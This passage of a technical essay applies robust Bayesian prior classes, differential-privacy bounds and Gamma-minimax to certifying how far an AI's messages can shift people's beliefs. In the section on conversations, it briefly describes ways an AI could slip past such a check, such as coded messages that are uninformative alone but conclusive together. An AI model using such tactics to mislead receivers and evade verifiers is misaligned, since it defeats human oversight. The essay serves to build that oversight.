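The difference comes from the ratio *H*/*M*, the message's probability in the state where it is most likely divided by its probability under the base prior. This ratio is 2.5 in the first example and 1,000 in the second. When a message is unlikely under the base prior, even a small η can put almost no limit on the posterior. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) also describes, in general terms, how classes built around a base prior give wider posterior ranges when the data conflict with that prior.

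The worst prior can also change from message to message. If the AI can send similarly specific messages about other neglected causes, each could move some engineer in the class to a posterior of about 0.91. They could not all move the same engineer that far, because an engineer who puts the whole stray 1 percent on software has none left for the other causes. A certificate that covers every engineer and every message must still allow for every pair of engineer and message.

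### Excluding implausible priors

The worst prior in a contamination class puts all its contaminating probability on a single state. When the states are values of a quantity, such as a price or a dose, few people have beliefs like that. Someone who thinks a price is probably near 100 dollars is unlikely to assign 10 percent probability to 317 dollars and none to 316.

Pericchi distinguishes two ways of reading a class of priors. Either every prior in the class has to be reasonable, or only the class as a whole does. A verifier who uses the class to represent possible people needs the first reading, because each implausible prior can widen the posterior range without protecting anybody.

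One remedy is to require unimodal distributions, which rise to a single peak and then fall. Besides arbitrary contaminations, Berger and Berliner consider symmetric unimodal ones and those that keep the whole prior unimodal. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) derives the posterior ranges when the contamination itself is unimodal, with or without symmetry.

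In *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors with Unimodality Preserving Contaminations*, Sivaganesan (1993) works through an example in which the whole prior must keep its single peak. The base prior for a quantity is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, η is 0.1, and the receiver sees a measurement with a standard error of 1. The proposition is that the quantity lies in its 95 percent posterior interval under the base prior. The table compares Sivaganesan's ranges with those from Huber's formulas for arbitrary contaminations.

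| Measurement | Interval | Range, arbitrary contaminations | Range, one peak required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.93 to 2.27 | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.945 to 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.40 to 3.60 | 0.55 to 0.97 | 0.861 to 0.963 |

The verifier may instead want an upper bound on the probability that the quantity lies outside the interval. After a measurement of 3, the highest posterior probability of this is 0.45 if the contaminations are arbitrary, but only 0.14 if they must have a single peak.

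The range narrows because the prior can have only one peak, which rules out a spike anywhere else. The receiver can still put more probability than the base prior does on values the message favours, but has to spread it over a plateau, so much of it falls on values the message favours less. For example, the prior that gives the figure of 0.963 is flat between 1.80 and 3.43.

Shape restrictions help less when a message is very surprising. Ruggeri reports an example by Shyamalkumar in which the base prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and η is again 0.1. After a measurement of 6 with a standard error of 1, the base receiver's estimate is 3. With arbitrary contaminations, the estimate can range from 2.61 to 8.48. Requiring the contaminations to be symmetric and unimodal narrows the range only to 2.87 to 5.87.

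A verifier also needs a reason to think that people's beliefs have one peak. Unimodality has no meaning for a list of suspects or mechanical faults, because such lists have no natural order. Even beliefs about a quantity can have two peaks, as when someone thinks a new tax will raise either almost nothing or a great deal.

### The density-ratio class

The density-ratio class also starts from a base prior. It limits how far the receiver may disagree with that prior about the relative probability of any two states. Each member comes from multiplying each state's base probability by some factor between 1 and *k*, then rescaling the results to add up to one. If one state is three times as probable as another under the base prior, then with *k* = 2 the receiver may consider it anywhere from 1.5 to 6 times as probable.

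The worst prior multiplies every true state by *k* and every false state by 1, which multiplies the prior odds of the proposition by *k*. A message then multiplies each state's weight by its likelihood, whatever factor the receiver started with. The factors therefore survive the update unchanged:

highest posterior odds = *k* × base posterior odds

lowest posterior odds = base posterior odds ÷ *k*

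With *k* = 2 and a base posterior of 0.5, the odds range from 1/2 to 2, and the posterior from 1/3 to 2/3. If the base receiver reached 0.5 from a prior of 0.2, the prior odds in the class ranged from 1/8 to 1/2, which are probabilities of 0.11 to 0.33. The highest odds are four times the lowest both before the first message and after any number of messages, so the verifier can follow the base receiver through a whole conversation and apply *k* at the end.

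The contamination class has no such stability. In the pump example, one message can raise the contaminating prior's share of the engineer's belief from 1 percent to 91 percent, and the next update starts from that larger share.

In *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, DeRoberts and Hartigan (1981) introduced a more general version, in which each state has its own lower and upper bound. They showed that Bayes' rule turns an interval of prior measures (distributions that need not add up to one) into an interval of posterior measures. According to *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (Wang, Evans and Nott, 2025), Wasserman proved in 1992 that density-ratio classes are the only ones that keep their form both when the receiver updates and when the analyst drops variables of no interest. A verifier who cares only about a medicine's safety can therefore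 ignore the receiver's other beliefs and still have a density-ratio class.

This stability comes with a strong assumption. If the base prior gives a state zero probability, every receiver in the class does too, because *k* times zero is zero, and no message can make them believe it. In the pump example, the highest posterior for a software fault under a density-ratio certificate would be zero, whatever the value of *k*. The engineer who privately gave the fault a 1 percent prior would still end at 91 percent, but the certificate would not cover that engineer because the prior is outside the class.

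A tiny base probability helps little. If the base prior gives software a probability of 1 in 100,000 and *k* is 2, the highest posterior after the same message is about 2 percent. To include the engineer who gave software a probability of 1 percent, the verifier would need a *k* of about 1,000. But with that *k*, a proposition with a base posterior of 0.5 could have any posterior from 0.001 to 0.999.

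The general version lets the verifier use loose bounds for neglected states and tight ones elsewhere. For the pump, both bounds on every mechanical cause could be 0.99 times its base probability, while the bounds on software are 0 and 0.01. The highest posterior for software is then 0.91 again. Wang and colleagues measure the width of such a class by the ratio of total upper weight to total lower weight. The message raises that ratio from 1.01 to 11.1, so the class keeps its form but becomes wider. The verifier also has to choose a pair of bounds for every state, which Pericchi warns can be very difficult.

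### Classes fixed by quantiles or moments

A verifier without a trustworthy base prior may still know some features of the receiver's beliefs, such as quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. For example, half the probability lies below the median, and the median and quartiles divide the probability into four equal parts.

Priors with the same quantiles can lead to very different estimates after the same message. Ruggeri repeats an example from Berger's 1985 textbook, in which an expert's belief is symmetric and unimodal, with a median of 0 and quartiles at −1 and 1. Both a normal distribution and a Cauchy distribution, which gives extreme values more probability, fit this description. After a measurement of 1 with a standard error of 1, the estimate is 0.69 with the normal prior and 0.52 with the Cauchy prior. After a measurement of 10, the estimates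 are 6.87 and 9.80, respectively.

A quantile class contains every prior that gives stated probabilities to a list of ranges. To find the highest posterior, the verifier concentrates each range's probability on one value. If the range contains a value that makes the proposition true, the verifier picks the most likely such value, meaning the one under which the message is most likely. Otherwise they pick the value under which the message is least likely. Let *T* be the sum of probability times likelihood over ranges of the first kind, and *F* the same sum over the rest. Then

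highest posterior = *T* ÷ (*T* + *F*)

The lowest posterior is 1 minus the highest posterior for the opposite proposition.

Ruggeri reports an example by Berger and O'Hagan that divides a quantity's possible values into six ranges and gives each range its probability under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2. The receiver then sees a measurement of 1.5 with a standard error of 1.

| Range | Prior probability | Posterior, normal prior | Posterior, quantile class | Posterior, one peak required |
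|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −2 | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 0 to 0.001 | 0 to 0.0002 |
| −2 to −1 | 0.16 | 0.007 | 0.001 to 0.029 | 0.006 to 0.011 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.26 | 0.103 | 0.024 to 0.272 | 0.095 to 0.166 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.390 | 0.208 to 0.600 | 0.322 to 0.447 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.16 | 0.390 | 0.265 to 0.625 | 0.353 to 0.473 |
| above 2 | 0.08 | 0.110 | 0 to 0.229 | 0 to 0.156 |

For the range from 1 to 2, the worst prior puts all 0.16 of the probability at 1.5, where the likelihood is highest. Scaling that likelihood to 1 gives *T* = 0.16. The prior puts the probability of every other range as far from 1.5 as that range allows. For the next range down, that point is 0, where the likelihood is 0.325. This gives *F* ≈ 0.096 and a highest posterior of 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.096) ≈ 0.625. Pericchi finds quantile classes natural to elicit but objects that they admit "very wild priors". Requiring the prior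 to have a single peak lowers the highest posterior to 0.473.

Specifying more quantiles also narrows the range. Ruggeri describes a study of gas pipes in which the quantiles came from company experts' opinions. For small, shallow pipes under streets, the estimated failure rate ranged from 0.147 to 0.305 per kilometre per year with three quantiles, and from 0.187 to 0.249 with seven.

Moments are averages, such as the receiver's expected value for a quantity or for its square. *Generalized moment theory and Bayesian robustness analysis for hierarchical mixture models* (Betrò, Bodini and Guglielmi, 2006) studies classes of priors that limit the averages of any chosen functions. These include quantile classes, because the probability of a range is the average of a function that equals 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. Moment classes have no general closed formula for the highest posterior,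 so the verifier has to solve an optimisation problem.

Suppose a product has been through ten safety tests, and the verifier knows only that the receiver expects one failure on average. The AI picks a test at random and truthfully reports that the product failed it. The probability of this message is the number of failures divided by ten. The proposition is that the product failed at least five tests.

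- A receiver who is sure of exactly one failure stays at a probability of zero.
- A receiver who gives 90 percent to no failures and 10 percent to ten failures also expects one on average. The report rules out no failures, so this receiver becomes certain of ten.

The range runs from 0 to 1, so a guarantee based on the mean alone rules out no posterior. Suppose the verifier also knows that the standard deviation of the receiver's belief is at most 1, which means the average squared number of failures is at most 2. The highest posterior then falls to 0.25. The prior that produces it gives probability 0.2 to no failures, 0.75 to one failure and 0.05 to five.

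### Computing the range and checking the answer

The posterior is a ratio, which makes it awkward to maximise directly. To test a ceiling *c*, however, the verifier can multiply out the denominator. The posterior is at most *c* exactly when

(1 − *c*) × weight of true states − *c* × weight of false states ≤ 0

The left side is linear in the prior, so the verifier maximises it over the class. The ceiling holds for every prior in the class if the maximum is zero or less. The verifier finds the highest posterior by adjusting *c* until the maximum is zero, a method that Ruggeri calls linearisation.

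With finitely many states, a linear function reaches its maximum over a credal set at an extreme point, meaning a prior that is not a mixture of other priors in the set, which can leave very few priors to check. Each extreme point of a contamination class puts all the stray probability on one state, as *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) explains, so a problem with 50 states has at most 50 candidates. Symmetric unimodal priors are mixtures of flat distributions centred on the peak.

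When finitely many linear inequalities define the class, the verifier can use linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear function under linear constraints. If the quantity has infinitely many possible values, the problem becomes a semi-infinite programme, which has finitely many unknowns but one constraint for each value. Betrò and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, some worst prior gives positive probability to at most one more state than the class has constraints. They also note that computing the result in practice may require a finite approximation. Checking a grid of values does not by itself prove a bound for the values in between.

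Ruggeri complains that ranges are easy to compute for "useless" classes, such as arbitrary contaminations, and hard to compute for some meaningful ones. The easy classes are still useful to a verifier, because a ceiling that holds for a large class also holds for every smaller class inside it. The verifier can therefore try arbitrary contaminations first and turn to unimodal ones only if the first bound is too loose.

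An optimiser's answer is not yet a proof, because the program may have missed a worse prior. The theory that Betrò and colleagues use supplies a proof in the form of an inequality that anyone can check state by state. In the safety-test example, let *n* be the number of failures. The inequality has two parts:

*n*(*n* − 1) ≥ 4*n* if *n* is at least 5

*n*(*n* − 1) ≥ 0 if *n* is less than 5

Both parts are easy to confirm for the eleven possible values of *n*. Averaged over any prior in the class, the left side is at most 2 − 1 = 1, and the right side is four times the part of the receiver's expected failures that comes from cases with five or more. That part is therefore at most 1/4. It equals the posterior, because the message's likelihood is proportional to *n* and the receiver expects one failure in total, so the posterior is at most 0.25 for every prior in the class.

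A checkable certificate would state the class of priors, the likelihood of each message in each state, and the proposition with its ceiling. It would also give, for each message, the multipliers that produce an inequality like this one. The checker only has to confirm the inequality in every state, so it does not rely on the program that found the inequality being correct. This fits the architecture of Dalrymple and colleagues. If the ceiling does not hold, the optimiser can instead supply a prior from the class that violates it, and the checker can confirm the violation with one application of Bayes' rule.

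An AI's policy may be acceptable even if it fails the ceiling. In the gas-pipe study, the company leaves a pipe alone if even the highest probability of an excessive failure rate is acceptable, replaces it if even the lowest is too high, and otherwise investigates further. With an acceptable probability of 0.2, the small, shallow pipes under streets need replacing if the company's threshold for an excessive rate is below 0.21, and can stay if it is above 0.32. Between these values, the decision depends on which prior is right. A verifier could treat a failed ceiling the same way, rejecting the policy only if even the lowest posterior exceeds the ceiling, and otherwise looking for better evidence about receivers.

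The certificate also requires a separate inequality for every message, and a chatbot can produce far more messages than anyone could list. A verifier would have to replace the exact likelihoods with bounds that hold for all messages at once.

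## Limits on belief change that hold for every prior

A verifier can cover all of an AI's possible messages at once by limiting how much more probable any message may be in one state of the world than in another. Write *L* for the largest ratio allowed. The AI's signalling policy meets the limit if, for every message and every pair of states,

probability in one state ≤ *L* × probability in the other

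Under this limit, the verifier doesn't need to know anything about the receiver's prior to calculate the furthest that any belief can move. Most of the mathematics comes from research on protecting personal data. Researchers proved the theorems for published statistics, not for AI, but the proof of the central bound uses only Bayes' rule.

### Why a set of priors is not enough

Suppose the verifier knows that every receiver gives a proposition a probability between 1 and 5 percent. A message with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the highest of these priors to 34 percent, and one with a ratio of 1,000 raises it to 98 percent. A message that the AI sends only when the proposition is true makes every receiver certain. Narrowing the set of priors doesn't prevent this, because a receiver who starts at exactly 1 percent also becomes certain. Without a limit on the messages, the set rules out only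 rises of more than 99 percentage points.

In the pump example, which had the same problem, one message raised an engineer's belief in a software fault from 1 to 91 percent. With *L* = 4, the message could have raised it to 3.9 percent at most.

The limit also applies to propositions that are true in several states. The probability of a message given such a proposition is an average of the message's probabilities in those states, weighted by the receiver's prior, so it can't fall outside the range of those probabilities. The likelihood ratio for any proposition therefore lies between 1/*L* and *L*, whatever the prior is.

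### The bound and its worst prior

Let *o* be the receiver's prior odds. The posterior odds are at most *L* × *o*, so after converting both to probabilities, the largest upward shift is

*Lo*/(1 + *Lo*) − *o*/(1 + *o*) = (*L* − 1) ÷ (*L* + 1 + *Lo* + 1/*o*)

Only the terms *Lo* and 1/*o* depend on the prior. Their product is always *L*, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Here that happens when *o* = 1/√*L*, which makes the sum 2√*L*. The shift is then as large as it can be:

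largest shift = (*L* − 1) ÷ (*L* + 1 + 2√*L*) = (√*L* − 1)/(√*L* + 1)

worst prior = 1/(1 + √*L*)

With *L* = 4, the largest shift is 1/3, from a prior of 1/3 to a posterior of 2/3. The worst prior and its posterior are always equally far from one half.

| *L* | Largest shift | Worst prior | Its posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
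| 9 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The same limit applies to downward shifts, because when the probability of a proposition falls, the probability of its negation rises by the same amount. The limit holds for every proposition about the state, so it also caps the total variation distance between prior and posterior.

A verifier who cares only about upward shifts in belief needs only an upper limit on the likelihood ratio. In the courtroom example, the message "acquit" never arrives when the defendant is guilty, so it lowers the probability of guilt to zero for any judge who isn't already certain of guilt, and no finite *L* bounds the likelihood ratios of the whole policy. But "convict" has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so it can't raise any judge's probability of guilt by more than 21 points.

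To cap everyone's shift at *s*, the verifier must keep *L* at or below ((1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*))². A cap of 20 points requires *L* to be at most 2.25. The same cap allowed a ratio of about 14 for the user who began at 2 percent in the medicines example, so covering every prior restricts truthful information much more. No posterior ceiling can hold for every prior, because someone may start above it.

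### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) explain it in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* using an imaginary respondent called Jessie. A dataset contains 523 women aged 52 if it includes her record, and 522 if someone replaces the record. The publisher adds random noise, so either number can appear whether or not her record is replaced. The standard limits how much more probable any published result is with her record than without it. The US Census Bureau used this approach for its 2020 redistricting data.

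Pure differential privacy, the original form of the standard, requires that no result be more than e^ε times as probable under one database as under a neighbouring one, which differs by one person's record. Setting *L* = e^ε gives the limit above, but only for neighbouring databases. One simple way to meet this requirement is randomised response, in which people answer a yes-or-no question but reverse their answer with a fixed probability. For *L* = 4, that probability is 1/5, so each answer is right 80 percent of the time, as accurate as the honest signal that moved a receiver from 0.2 to 0.5. That shift of 0.3 is just under the maximum of 1/3.

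Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2014), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, worked out what differential privacy means for an observer who updates by Bayes' rule. They compare two posteriors that the observer could reach from the same published result, rather than the observer's prior and posterior. One posterior assumes the publisher used a person's actual record, and the other assumes the publisher replaced it with a default value. If a mechanism is ε-differentially private, the total variation distance between these posteriors is at most e^ε − 1, whatever the observer's prior.

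The converse also holds approximately. If the two posteriors never differ by more than ε/2, the mechanism satisfies the standard with 3ε in place of ε, provided ε is at most 0.45. Neither direction is exact. For example, a ratio limit of 1.1 guarantees that the posteriors differ by at most 0.1, but that gap guarantees only a ratio limit of about 1.8.

No informative study could keep every reader's posterior close to their prior, so privacy researchers try to limit only the changes in belief that depend on one person's participation. For example, an insurer who reads a study linking smoking to lung disease raises a smoker's premium whether or not that smoker took part.

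Someone verifying an AI's influence usually wants to compare the posterior with the prior. Bailie and Gong (2024) bound this change in *General Inferential Limits Under Differential and Pufferfish Privacy*. For any prior, the posterior probability of a hypothesis stays within a factor of e^(ε*d*) of its prior probability, where *d* is the largest number of records by which two databases that the observer still considers possible can differ. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 if only one record is in doubt, and about 22,000 if 100 records are. Bailie and Gong show that the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, and acknowledge that it can become almost uninformative as a dataset grows.

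The insurer can learn about smoking because a link between smoking and disease changes many records at once. A verifier who limits the ratio between every pair of states imposes a far stricter rule than differential privacy. It restricts what the AI can teach as well as how it can mislead.

### Which equivalences are exact

Bailie and Gong also restate the standard using intervals of measures, which DeRobertis and Hartigan introduced for sets of priors. Here the interval contains distributions of published results. A mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy if and only if its distribution of results under any database lies between 1/*L* and *L* times its distribution under each neighbour.

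Their bound limits belief change by limiting the ratios, and they add a partial converse: if the ratios have no finite limit, no finite factor can keep the posterior near the prior for every observer. Other measures of distance between distributions can't replace the ratio. In an example from Kasiviswanathan and Smith, a mechanism picks one of *n* people at random and publishes that person's full record. Changing one record alters the distribution of results by only 1/*n* in total variation, yet every result exposes someone completely. Similarly, an AI that sends a conclusive message once in a thousand conversations could pass a test based on total variation.

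The closest match to the shift bound comes from Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*. They consider an observer who knows everything about the database except whether it includes one particular person. Only two states remain, so *L* limits the ratio between them directly. They prove that pure differential privacy is equivalent to each of three limits on this observer's belief:

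- The posterior odds stay within a factor of *L* of the prior odds.
- The posterior probability stays within a factor of *L* of the prior probability.
- The probability moves by at most (√*L* − 1)/(√*L* + 1).

All three equivalences hold exactly in both directions, provided the limit on belief applies to every prior, every database and every person. For shifts, the worst prior shows why a limit on belief also limits the ratio. If some message had a ratio above *L*, a receiver who started at 1/(1 + √*L*) would move further than the limit allows. A verifier who proved that nobody ever moves by more than 1/3 would therefore also have proved that no message has a ratio above 4.

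The same ratio limit controls both relative risk and absolute changes in probability. The third limit therefore addresses the objection that differential privacy controls relative risk, when people care more about absolute changes.

The worst prior also matters for testing. Kazan and colleagues describe a company that uses ε = 1.8, so *L* is about 6. An observer who starts at 50 percent can reach 86 percent, a shift of 36 points, while one who starts at 29 percent can reach 71 percent, a shift of 42 points. Someone who tested an AI only on undecided people could likewise underestimate how far it can move others.

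### What carries over to an AI's messages

The shift bound applies to any receiver who reads the AI's messages correctly and updates by Bayes' rule, but it is hard to show that an AI meets the ratio limit. A privacy engineer chooses the noise and can therefore calculate *L* from a formula. A language model's next-word probabilities give the probability of a reply given a prompt, but the verifier needs the probability of the reply given a state of the world. That probability depends on what the model would have learned in training, or looked up, if the proposition had been false.

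The problem is easier when the relevant fact reaches the model through an input that the verifier can edit. If an AI checks a database of dangerous medicines, the verifier can run the same conversation with an entry flagged and then unflagged, much like replacing Jessie's record, and compare how likely each reply is. But sampling a few thousand replies can't establish a limit that covers every message. A reply might appear once in a million conversations with one version of the entry and never with the other. The ratio of its two probabilities would then be infinite, and the sample would probably miss it.

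A verifier could instead require noise in the AI's answers. Suppose the AI may answer only "safe" or "dangerous", and a separate program reverses the answer 20 percent of the time. Each answer then has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 in every state, whatever the AI intends, so *L* is at most 0.8/0.2 = 4. The verifier doesn't need a model of the AI, but one answer in five is the opposite of what the AI intended.

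This method doesn't extend to ordinary conversation. If the AI chose among 1,000 replies, and the program either passed on that choice or replaced it with one of the others at random, *L* = 4 would require the program to pass on the intended reply only 0.4 percent of the time.

Training a model with differential privacy doesn't provide the limit either, because it restricts how much any one training record can affect the model, and a fact about the world may affect many records. If the fact changes 100 records and ε is 0.1 per record, the ratio can reach 22,000, which allows a belief to shift by 0.99.

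### Growth over a conversation

Likelihood ratios multiply from one message to the next, which privacy researchers call composition. If each message has a ratio of at most *r*, then *n* messages together have a ratio of at most *r*ⁿ, and the verifier uses that number as *L*. With *r* = 1.5:

| Messages | Combined ratio | Largest shift | Worst prior | Its posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
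| 2 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 58 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

A limit that seems strict for one message barely restricts the total shift over twenty. The person at greatest risk also changes, because one message moves someone who starts near 50 percent the most, while twenty can move someone from 2 percent to 98 percent. To keep the total shift below 0.20 over twenty messages, the verifier would have to limit each message to a ratio of about 1.04.

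The ratio for each message has to be calculated given the earlier messages. Suppose an AI secretly tosses a coin, then states a fact correctly if it lands heads and incorrectly if it lands tails. Later, it reports how the coin landed. Neither message alone gives any information about the fact, but together they determine it. A verifier who checked each message in isolation would find a ratio of 1 both times, even though the second message has an infinite ratio given the first.

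The verifier must also decide when to reset the count. Beliefs persist after a conversation ends, so a limit per conversation allows much larger shifts in someone who returns every day. Kazan and colleagues consider a similar case where an organisation publishes daily statistics about its users under a fairly strict limit. With 99 percent probability, an observer's belief about whether someone uses the service shifts by at most 38 points after a week and 67 after a month.

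### Guarantees that hold with high probability

The combined ratio reaches its maximum only if every message favours the same side as strongly as possible. Suppose there are twenty messages, each an independent answer that is right 60 percent of the time, so each has a ratio of 1.5. If the proposition is true, the chance that all twenty answers favour it is less than 1 in 25,000, and the chance that at most sixteen do is 98 percent. In that case, the four or more unfavourable answers cancel as many favourable ones, which leaves a combined ratio of at most 1.5¹², or about 130. The shift is then at most 0.84 for any prior, compared with 0.97 in the worst case, where all twenty answers agree.

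Privacy researchers have two main ways to allow for rare failures. Probabilistic differential privacy requires the ratio to stay within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Approximate differential privacy, which is more common in practice, requires for every set of results that

probability under one database ≤ *L* × probability under the other + δ

People often read the second definition as if it were the first, a mistake that both Kifer and colleagues and Kazan and colleagues warn against. The second gives a somewhat weaker limit on the ratio. For any failure probability δ′ larger than δ, the ratio stays within

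*L*′ = (δ′*L* + δ)/(δ′ − δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ′. If *L* = 4, δ is one in a million and δ′ is 1 percent, *L*′ is 4.0005, so almost nothing is lost. If δ is half a percent, *L*′ is 9. Approximate differential privacy has the advantage that it survives later processing of the messages, which the probabilistic version may not.

Kazan and colleagues show which implications preserve the numbers *L* and δ:

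| Limit on messages | Limit on belief | From messages to belief | From belief to messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | posterior, ratio or shift | exact | exact |
| Probabilistic | posterior or ratio | exact | exact |
| Probabilistic | shift | exact | weaker |
| Approximate | posterior or ratio | weaker | exact |
| Approximate | shift | weaker | weaker |

In the second row, for example, a verifier can move between the two kinds of limit without loss. Shifts are harder because the worst prior for a rise differs from the worst prior for a fall. The limits on rises and falls may each fail with probability δ, so a verifier who infers a limit on messages from a limit on shifts may have to accept a failure probability of 2δ. These results cover databases that differ by adding or removing one person. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*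 (2026) extends part of the approximate case to databases of fixed size, in which one record replaces another.

Advanced composition uses the fact that messages partly cancel to give a better bound for long sequences. For *n* messages that each satisfy the pure limit with the same ε, the total is

*n*ε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2*n* ln(1/δ))

where simple addition gives *n*ε. The second term grows with the square root of *n*, so the formula helps when there are many weak messages. Kazan and colleagues consider releases with ε = 0.05, each of which has a ratio of about 1.05, and an observer who starts at 50 percent. With 95 percent probability, the observer's posterior stays below 80 percent for about 28 releases under simple addition and 51 under advanced composition. An optimal composition theorem extends this to 96.

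For a short conversation with stronger messages, the advanced formula can give a weaker limit than simple addition. With twenty messages at a ratio of 1.5, simple addition gives a total of 8.1, while the advanced formula gives 8.5 at a failure probability of 5 percent and a higher total at lower probabilities. Even a small failure probability leads to many failures when an AI has many users. If the guarantee fails in 1 percent of conversations, it fails in 10,000 out of a million.

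The failure probability may also be wrong if the receiver is wrong about the world. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe an observer who is sure that a database contains either only zeros or a single 1, when every entry is really a 1. Suppose there are 1,000 entries, and the publisher releases their sum plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. A result near 1,000 is about 22,000 times as probable if the database has a single 1 as if it has none, so an observer who began at even odds becomes almost certain of the single 1. Such a result was almost bound to happen, but the observer thought it practically impossible, so a guarantee that averages over the observer's beliefs gives it almost no weight. A pure limit avoids this problem because it covers every result.

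### What a set of priors adds

Once the verifier has a limit on the ratio, knowing something about the receiver's prior can tighten the bound. The largest possible shift grows as the prior rises towards 1/(1 + √*L*) and shrinks beyond it. If the set of priors contains that value, knowing the set doesn't tighten the bound. Otherwise, the largest shift comes from the prior in the set closest to that value.

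With *L* = 4, a prior of 1/3 can shift upward the most. If no receiver's prior exceeds 0.05, the prior closest to 1/3 is 0.05, which can rise to 0.17. The largest upward shift is then about 0.12, roughly a third of what it would be without this restriction, and no posterior can exceed 0.17. A set of priors can limit the posterior even when it doesn't reduce the largest shift. If priors lie between 0.1 and 0.4, the set includes 1/3, so the shift can still reach 1/3, but no posterior can exceed 0.73.

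Pufferfish privacy, a variant of differential privacy, comes close to using a credal set. Its user lists the priors an attacker might hold and the pairs of hypotheses the attacker should not be able to tell apart. Bailie and Gong show that a mechanism satisfies the definition if and only if, for every prior on the list, no result changes the odds between two paired hypotheses by more than a factor of *L*.

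Listing the priors can permit more informative messages. The earlier medical test detects every severe case and 60 percent of mild ones, with false alarms for 10 percent of healthy patients. A positive result is therefore 10 times as likely for a severely ill patient as for a healthy one. If every admissible prior makes mild illness at least as likely as severe illness, a positive result is at most 8 times as likely for an ill patient as for a healthy one. A verifier who allowed a ratio of up to 8 could then approve the positive result, but would have to reject it if the limit had to hold for every prior.

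A set's contribution to the shift bound shrinks as a conversation goes on, because the worst prior moves towards zero. With a ratio of 1.5 per message, the largest upward shifts are:

| Messages | Any prior | Priors of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

By the fifteenth message, the worst prior has fallen below 0.05 and lies inside the set, so the set no longer tightens the bound. Even if the verifier could show that no prior exceeds 0.01, the set would tighten the bound only until the twenty-third message.

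## Choosing a messaging policy against the worst prior: Gamma-minimax

A verifier can use a limit on likelihood ratios to decide which signalling policies are acceptable, but not which of them is best. For example, an AI that says nothing would meet every such limit, even though it gives people no information. To choose between policies, the verifier needs a loss that counts both the harm of moving people's beliefs and the harm of leaving them uninformed, and a rule for comparing losses when they don't know the receiver's prior.

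### The rule and its rivals

Write *r*(π, δ) for the expected loss of policy δ when the receiver's prior is π, and Γ (capital gamma) for the credal set. A Gamma-minimax policy is one that minimises

largest *r*(π, δ) over all priors π in Γ

*Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) explains that this rule lies between two older ones. If Γ contains a single prior, it becomes the Bayes rule, which picks the policy with the smallest expected loss under that prior. If Γ contains every possible prior, it becomes ordinary minimax, which guards against the worst case, however unlikely.

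Gamma-minimax regret replaces the loss with the regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available alternative. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) measures regret against someone who knows the true state of the world. The example below instead measures it against someone who knows the prior, which is a natural comparison for a verifier whose problem is that the prior is hidden.

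E-admissibility, a rule due to Isaac Levi, keeps only the policies that are best under at least one prior in the set. Unlike Gamma-minimax, it is not based on the worst case.

### Three policies and two groups of receivers

Suppose a receiver must judge whether a claim is true. An AI that knows the answer can stay silent, disclose the answer, or send a report that is right 75 percent of the time. The receiver knows which policy the AI follows. For a receiver with a given prior, let

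loss = probability of a wrong judgement + 0.8 × largest belief shift that any message can cause

The probability of a wrong judgement comes from the receiver's own prior. The weight of 0.8 is a value judgement about how bad it is to move people's beliefs.

Silence leaves beliefs unchanged, but a receiver who starts at 0.4 judges the claim false and expects to be wrong 40 percent of the time. Full disclosure prevents every error, but it can move a receiver from 0.3 to 1, which incurs a loss of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The report has a likelihood ratio of 3, so anyone who starts between 0.25 and 0.75 follows it. Those receivers are wrong 25 percent of the time, and their beliefs move by at most 0.27.

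| Prior | Silence | Full disclosure | 75 percent report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The losses are symmetric around a prior of 0.5. If the credal set runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the worst-case losses are 0.50 for silence, 0.56 for full disclosure and about 0.46 for the report, so the report is the Gamma-minimax choice. It remains so for any weight on belief shifts from 0.58 to 0.93.

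Now suppose the receivers are sceptics whose priors lie between 0.01 and 0.2. The report raises even the least sceptical receiver's belief only from 0.2 to 0.43, so it changes nobody's judgement. They are still wrong up to 20 percent of the time, and the shift of 0.23 adds to the loss. Silence has the smallest worst-case loss at 0.20, compared with 0.38 for the report and 0.79 for full disclosure, which can move someone from 0.01 to 1.

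That result relies on the sceptics' own estimate of how often they are wrong. If claims of this kind were true 90 percent of the time, silence would leave the sceptics wrong 90 percent of the time, a loss of 0.90. Full disclosure would do better, with a loss of 0.79. A verifier who knows how often such claims are true should therefore use that figure to calculate the errors, and use the receivers' priors only to calculate how far their beliefs shift.

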